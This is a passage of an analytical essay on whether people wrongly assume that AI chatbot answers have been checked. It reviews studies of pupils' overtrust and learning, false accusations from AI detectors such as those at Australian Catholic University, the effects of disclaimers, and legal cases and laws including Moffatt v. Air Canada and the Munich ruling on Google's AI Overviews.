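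*Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on classroom workshops with 26 American girls of middle-school age. The girls judged screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong answers as correct 59 per cent of the time.

One wrong answer gave 32,874 times 34,918 as 1,147,010, about a thousand times too small. A girl who hesitated over it reasoned that "calculators can easily get the answers and have for many years". Others found answers convincing because ChatGPT showed its working or numbered the steps in a set of instructions.

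These girls trusted the answers without supposing that anyone had checked them. Current chatbots are much better at long multiplication, but a child can still wrongly assume that a computer must be good at facts.

### Why school changes the problem

Teachers already have the answers to the homework they set. They set it so that pupils will learn how to find those answers, whereas an adult who asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache needs the answer itself. Because the homework is meant to build the pupil's knowledge, the pupil doesn't yet know enough to spot a chatbot's mistake. Even a right answer can do harm if the pupil copies it and learns nothing.

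*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners notice a chatbot's errors. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook or search the web. Each answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it well.

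Even so, learners had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who didn't. Scores fell furthest among people who knew least about statistics. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners know too little for this to help them much.

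The researchers chose the errors, so the study doesn't show how often a real tutoring chatbot misleads anyone. But it is good evidence that a textbook, a search engine and a cash reward are not enough to make beginners catch mistakes.

### Whether pupils learn more or less with AI

The best-known trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found that pupils did better with AI and then worse without it. It involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints but never the full solution. GPT Tutor also had correct solutions and lists of common mistakes that teachers had written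 for each problem.

An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimated effects, which imply these average scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than those who had used only books, but did not think they had learned less.

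Wrong answers seem to explain little of this. GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time in the researchers' tests, and its errors lowered practice scores. But each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and pupils did not do detectably worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problems. Simple arithmetic slips, which pupils could have caught, lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. The researchers conclude that pupils were mostly copying. Current models would get far more of these problems right, but that wouldn't help pupils learn if they copy the answers, and it might make copying more tempting.

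Newer trials are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test right afterwards and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. Neither test allowed AI, but some students broke the rules on the first, which may have inflated its result. Nobody did on the second, though the gain there is less certain because it was only borderline statistically significant.

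How students used AI seems to matter a great deal. The few who had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. Students who used AI to explain things kept more of their gains. The students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic.

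Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain in learning of 0.19 standard deviations. The Turkish result is therefore not typical, although many of the 14 tested specially designed tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five UK schools. In the trial, 66.2 per cent of pupils with an AI tutor solved new problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent of those with human tutors alone. But human tutors supervised the AI and could rewrite each message before a pupil saw it, so the pupils got checked answers, which few children get at home.

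Better homework is weak evidence of learning. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved the homework of 148 students but had no significant effect on their exams. FutureEd describes a larger study of mathematics students by Rismanchian and colleagues. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of word problems answered correctly in supervised tests fell from roughly two-thirds to about 60 per cent, while unsupervised results improved. Results on graphing problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot, did not fall. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, but a general decline in mathematical ability would probably have lowered the graphing results too.

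### What teachers check

Pupils have good reason to think a teacher has checked a worksheet, even if AI wrote it. The teacher's check protects the whole class, and teachers should find errors more easily than pupils, at least in their own subject.

There seems to be no good survey of how often teachers review AI-written materials or marks before using them. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, an interview study of trainee science teachers, warns that pressure to finish tasks quickly may lower standards of checking. This is plausible because teachers often use AI to save time, and checking takes up some of the time saved.

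Feedback from AI needs checking. The University of Wollongong tested SmartTest, a chatbot that questioned law students and commented on their answers. When the questions described a legal problem to solve, between 40 and 54 per cent of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. With simpler short-answer questions, 6 to 27 per cent did. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the students who most need feedback would be the least able to notice them.

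Some mistakes in feedback are harmless because they are obvious. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, mentions a student who would quickly realise that an answer marked wrong was right. The researchers worry more about convincing explanations that "silently" teach a wrong idea. In six cases, for example, the AI failed to mention that Spearman's correlation suits ranked data. A student who learned from that feedback might use the wrong method for years.

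### Students accused by a detector

The clearest documented harm in education comes from staff who trusted AI detectors to catch students using AI. These programs estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a piece of text. The score is itself an AI answer, so somebody needs to check it before acting on it.

Y94 (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. ACU used a detector made by Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism software. Turnitin had warned that the detector "may not always be accurate" and that universities should not punish anyone on its score alone. But according to NDTV, students had to prove their innocence in cases that rested on a single AI-generated report. Dataconomy reports that the university told students to hand over their notes and their complete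 internet search histories.

One of the accused was Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. Bergin (2025), who investigated the cases for ABC News, writes that she received the accusation by email while on a hospital placement and applying for jobs. Her transcript read "results withheld" during the six-month investigation, a serious penalty before anyone had decided whether she had cheated.

Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. Tania Broadley, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, called the reported figures "substantially overstated" and said that about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some whose cases were upheld may have been innocent but unable to prove it, particularly if they hadn't kept their drafts. The university can't be said to have falsely accused 6,000 people,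 but even a few hundred false accusations would be a serious failure. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

The staff probably didn't think somebody had checked the score, because they had a written warning that it could be wrong. They may instead have mistakenly treated it like a plagiarism report, which is much stronger evidence. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism software, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a copied paragraph has a source that anyone can look up. A detector's score has no such source, so a tutor who doubts it can't check it that way.

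### How often detectors accuse honest writers

The measured error rates of AI detectors vary widely. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by people whose first language was not English. The detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written. Some detectors have since improved a great deal. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 evaluation in which one detector, Pangram, produced almost no false positives.

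Yet when Contractor and Reyes used Pangram themselves, it flagged 6.6 per cent of the text written by students who were not allowed AI and had proctors watching them. They suggest that some of these students broke the rules, some wrote in a style that resembles AI, and some flags were errors. If researchers who watched the students write can't tell which explanation is right, a tutor who sees only the finished essay has little chance of doing so. The tutor also has to decide what counts as an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways to classify a person's writing that AI has lightly edited, as AI text or as human text with assistance.

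Even a very low error rate produces many false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays, and each flag leads to an accusation, 1,000 honest essays will produce 10 false accusations. If the same pile also contains 100 essays written by AI and the detector catches 80 of them, one accused student in nine is innocent. If only 10 essays are by AI and it catches 8, more than half of the accused are innocent, although the detector is just as accurate. A student who hands in 24 honest essays over a degree would have about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false accusation if the errors fell at random. They probably don't, so a student whose natural style resembles AI writing could be accused repeatedly.

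Many students who never face a false accusation still fear one. In the Safer Internet Day survey, 53 per cent of children worried that their school might think they had used AI when they hadn't. Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* reports that 52 per cent of Australian students ranked false accusation among their top three fears about AI. UTS (2026) describes extreme anxiety among students who had been through a formal misconduct investigation, whatever its cause.

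Cheating is still a problem for universities. Goldbach cites research for England's higher education regulator which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort. Chopra (2026) reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that American universities are nevertheless turning away from detectors. Goldbach recommends that universities assess how students develop and defend their work. For example, a tutor could ask a student to explain a paragraph, which tests whether the student understands it without the tutor having to guess who wrote it. Such conversations take far longer than reading a detector's score, and a nervous student might do badly.

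### Teaching pupils to check

Many children get little teaching about AI. In the Internet Matters survey, 57 per cent had talked about it with a teacher or their school, but only 18 per cent of those, or about one child in ten overall, remembered more than one conversation. Among parents who had discussed AI with their child, 34 per cent had covered how to judge whether its content is true. Children seem willing to learn, since 51 per cent of those in the Safer Internet Day survey wanted more lessons on using AI safely and responsibly.

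Showing children a chatbot's mistakes can change what they think of it. After the American girls learned which answers were wrong, one asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions "if it can't even do a multiplication problem". In one of the two workshops, some girls had already started working out the multiplication themselves, and others copied them. In that group, 36 per cent accepted the wrong answer, compared with 67 per cent in the other. Seeing a classmate check may be more persuasive than a warning, though the groups were tiny. Solyst and colleagues did not study whether the girls later checked more at home.

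Changing the chatbot can also help. A later experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. The effects on learning were mixed, perhaps because constant uncertainty did not help learners tell which answers to doubt. Shorter replies helped them spot faulty logic but did not make them consult other sources more.

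Contractor and Reyes describe two trials of written advice to students, which had uneven results. In one, the advice raised later test scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. Both trials were about learning rather than checking. There seems to be no good evidence that lessons in verification make pupils check more often months later.

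Pupils also need to know enough about a subject for checking to be worthwhile. Tiffany Li, who led the experiments with planted errors, suggests that teachers keep chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time, and introduce chatbots for revision once the students know the basics. By then, students have some chance of noticing a wrong answer.

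## Who is expected to do the checking: users, companies or the law

Chatbot companies tell users to check the answers. That is too much to ask of a pupil learning about photosynthesis for the first time, and may be too much to ask of a patient or a taxpayer. The alternatives are to make the companies check the answers, or to rely on doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who already have a legal duty to take care.

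### The case for leaving it to users

The best argument for making users responsible is that only they know what they will do with an answer. A chatbot can't distinguish a question about paracetamol from someone with a headache, someone with a sick child or someone writing a quiz. Users can phone to confirm details of a £2,000 holiday and leave a recipe unchecked, while a company that checked every answer equally would waste most of its effort. Companies also warn users about mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, quote the notice that ChatGPT displayed in January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information."

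One argument against relying on users to check answers is that they need to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the company knows far more about that than they do. The warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is equally true whether it gets one answer in 500 wrong or one in 20. Leaving the checking to users is fair only if the warning gets them to check when they should.

### Whether warnings work

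Greussing and colleagues tested a warning on 508 German adults in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and read a conversation on the subject between a user and an invented chatbot called ChatAI. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. They rated it as very slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. Many participants probably paid little attention to what they read, since 55 per cent failed a question about whether they remembered being told about the data sources. But excluding those people barely changed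 the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

Warnings could still be useful, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. ChatAI's answer was also correct, so participants had no error to catch. The researchers asked for opinions but didn't observe whether anyone checked other sources. A warning might leave average trust unchanged and still prompt a few people to read the leaflet. Greussing and colleagues suspect that their warning was too general, and cite research in which warnings about specific claims worked better.

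Other experiments suggest that warnings can make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. A disclaimer and two other measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to accept advice and when to reject it. This isn't surprising, because a disclaimer that is the same under every answer doesn't show which ones to doubt.

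A convincing answer can also lead users to disregard a standing notice. In F-Secure's survey, 47 per cent of users said they don't question a response further if it sounds right, though most of them have presumably seen such notices many times.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

A warning inside the answer might be harder to ignore than one at the bottom of the screen, but models seem to have almost stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers containing an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for models from 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97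 per cent for 2025.

The first figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the last from four. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety, where disclaimers might have helped most. The researchers used the models through the programming interface, which doesn't show the notices that an app displays around the answer.

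The reported share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell similarly, from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent, but the second figure is doubtful. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a disclaimer with 27 per cent of mammograms and 69 per cent of chest X-rays, and a simple average across the four models would be about 10 per cent.

A newer count seems to show the opposite. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found that 97 per cent of 908 answers, collected from four models in July 2025, indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. This advice tended to be stronger in more urgent cases.

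The two counts measure different things. Sharma and colleagues excluded phrases such as "consult your physician", which Reis counted. Reis also used only questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person, and "see a doctor" is natural advice for them. Models therefore seem to have largely stopped saying that they aren't doctors, but they still advise most patients to see one.

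Advice to see a doctor is probably the more useful of the two, because a patient who follows it will see someone who can catch an error. But it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the answer has been checked, because a doctor who had approved the answer might well have included the same advice.

### The case for making companies check

Companies have better information about errors than users do, earn money from the answers, and can make one correction that protects everyone who asks the same question. Some of their information, such as the flags that OpenAI's monitors put on health answers, is about individual replies.

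*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, concludes that Google is capable of safeguarding its AI summaries against conspiracy theories and should do so on more topics. The researchers compared summaries on two theories for a week in January 2026. The summaries rarely mentioned the old theory that aircraft trails are secret weather control. Years earlier, Google had demoted search results promoting that theory. On the newer theory that "15-minute cities" are a plan to control residents, 12.5 per cent of the summaries presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

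The main objection to making companies pay for every error is that a company can know that 5 per cent of its answers are wrong without knowing which ones. To avoid paying, it might refuse to answer whole categories of questions, and people who can't afford a doctor or an accountant would lose most. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, raises a similar worry about search engines becoming too restrictive. The objection is a good one, but it does little to justify withholding error rates and warning flags, which companies could publish without refusing any questions.

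### The case for relying on professionals

A doctor, solicitor or accountant must take reasonable care whatever tools they use. They know the subject and the client, they usually carry insurance, and courts and professional regulators can punish them. Judges have referred lawyers to regulators for citing invented cases. Making professionals responsible for checking AI answers needs no new law and no agreement about how language models work.

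But professionals can check only the answers they see, and many people who ask AI about their health never follow up with a professional. Professionals who do see an answer may still miss its mistakes, as the radiologists did with the mammograms. Professional duties are a sensible safeguard when AI drafts a letter in a hospital or a law firm, but they offer little protection to someone using a chatbot alone.

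### Whom the public holds responsible

In an international survey of more than 18,000 people in 17 markets, the polling company YouGov asked who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information:

| Most to blame | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The company using the chatbot | 54% |
| The developer of the chatbot | 26% |
| The customer | 3% |
| Nobody | 3% |

Asked more generally, 71 per cent said companies should be responsible for what their chatbots tell people. The share ranged from 57 per cent in France to 81 per cent in Great Britain. Only slightly more said the same about wrong information from customer service staff (76 per cent) and on company websites (79 per cent), so most people don't seem to think using AI gives a company much of an excuse.

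In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 per cent of users said that they were responsible for checking. F-Secure describes this in one place as "fully or mostly" their responsibility and in another as "full or partial", which is a much weaker claim. Even the stronger wording is compatible with YouGov's result, because users can accept that they should check an answer and still blame a company when it is wrong. YouGov also asked about chatbots that speak for a particular business, such as an airline, while F-Secure asked about chatbots in general.

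Amel Bourdoucen, the researcher who wrote F-Secure's report, argues that even if users feel responsible for checking answers, developers should have to make an AI system show its uncertainty if it sounds confident whether or not it is right.

### A refund from Air Canada

In the best-known early case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He relied on that answer, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot's reply linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

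In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, because he had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

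The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot probably wasn't a modern language model, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. But the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology. Moffatt reasonably assumed that a company stands behind the information on its own website, and the link to the correct policy was not enough to make him responsible for checking the chatbot's answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that still give made-up answers resembling company policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that leave businesses to pay for those answers.

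### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A general search engine is a harder case, because its summaries are mostly about other people's affairs. The leading decision is LG München I (2026), which a regional court in Munich issued on 28 May. Two related publishers of books and magazines had sued Google over statements about them in its AI Overviews.

On 20 January, a search for the publishers' online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began "Yes". Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word. According to the Overview, the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The text included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to consider a lawyer. According to a second Overview, six days later, the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

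The AI had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. A similar Overview still appeared eight days later, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

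German courts have usually held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are different because they are Google's own statements. They answer the question in their own words, and the ones in this case made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers therefore couldn't have sued the owners of those pages, and if Google weren't responsible, nobody would be. The court also pointed out that Google could have compared the Overviews with their sources without contacting anyone, but hadn't done so even after the complaints.

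Google argued at the hearing that users can check an Overview by following its links, and know they need to because they shouldn't trust AI blindly. Kasianenko and colleagues say Google argued that it warns users about errors, but the judgment records only the claim that users know. The court accepted that this claim might be true but rejected the defence. German newspapers are responsible for a false front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside would correct it, and the court applied the same rule to AI Overviews. It found that these Overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers generally had no reason to check them. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

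The court came close to saying that people assume AI answers have already been checked, but it had no survey of what Google's users believe and was making a legal judgment about what a reasonable reader may assume. It is also unclear whether a visible warning would have changed the outcome. A warning would have answered the point about unreliability, but not the principle that a chance to check doesn't excuse a false statement.

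The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the publishers lost on two points. One concerned the claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it true.

The decision is a preliminary injunction and may not last. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and no outcome seems to have been reported yet. Google maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

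Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It held that users see such summaries as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (SKW Schwarz, 2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the two rulings need not conflict, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and each statement in those Overviews linked to a search result that supported it. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by late October two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

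The Munich ruling protects people and companies that an AI answer defames, but not people who act on the answer. A customer who read the Overview, refused to pay a genuine bill and ended up with extra charges would need a different legal argument to recover those charges from Google.

### Laws about what users are told

California has a law aimed more directly at false beliefs. AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companies from using words in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed health professional is providing its advice. State licensing boards can enforce it. An app that calls itself "your online doctor" would be an obvious target. A heading such as OpenAI's "Built with physicians" may well be lawful, because it describes how the company made the product. The law also doesn't help people who assume a doctor has approved the answers when the company never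 suggested it.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to give companies until 2 December to add the marks for systems already on the market.

The Act also requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. For a European reader, a missing label on a news article could therefore mean that a person reviewed AI-written text, but it could also mean that a person wrote the article or that the publisher ignored the law. Even if a person did review the article, they may not have checked its facts.

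The rulings and laws deal with different parts of the problem:

| Ruling or law | Does it correct false beliefs about checking? | Does it deal with wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | No | Yes, by compensating a customer who relied on one |
| Munich ruling | No, though it rejects the excuse that users could check | Yes, if the answer unlawfully damages someone's reputation |
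| California's AB 489 | It stops companies from encouraging one such belief | No |
| EU transparency duties | They reveal that AI produced the content, but not whether anyone checked a chatbot's reply | No |

None of them requires a company to tell a chatbot user whether anyone has checked the answer on the screen.

### What a truthful statement would have to say

A useful statement would identify who or what did the checking, which claims they checked, what they checked them against, and what they left unchecked. For the paracetamol question, it might read, "A program compared the four-gram limit with the official leaflet. Nobody has checked whether it is safe for you." For most answers today, an accurate statement would be that nobody has checked them.

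The software that runs a check should use its own records to produce the statement about that check. A language model writing the statement could make up a check as easily as it makes up a book title.

Shorter labels would be tempting, but they could be accurate and still mislead:

| Label | What it might truthfully mean | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Sources verified" | The linked pages exist | The pages support the answer |
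| "Reviewed by doctors" | Doctors scored sample answers before release | A doctor read this answer |
| "Fact-checked" | A program checked one figure | Every claim is right |
| "Human oversight" | Staff read some conversations afterwards | Somebody would have stopped a wrong answer |

Labelling only some answers creates a further risk. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. If a chatbot marked a few answers as doubtful, users might likewise assume that the rest had been checked.

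Even a real check can leave people worse off if its label overstates how reliable it is. Suppose again that 5 per cent of answers about cancelling a £2,000 holiday are wrong, and that a £10 phone call exposes four-fifths of the errors. A woman who knows this makes the call, and her average cost is £30, made up of £10 for the call and £20 for the errors it misses. The company then adds an automatic check that corrects half of the wrong answers, and labels every answer "Checked". If she takes the label to mean she needn't call, her average cost rises to £50, because 2.5 per cent of the answers are still wrong and she no longer catches any of them. If the label had read "Checked by a program, but about one in 40 answers like this is still wrong", she would have had good reason to call, and her average cost would have fallen to £20.
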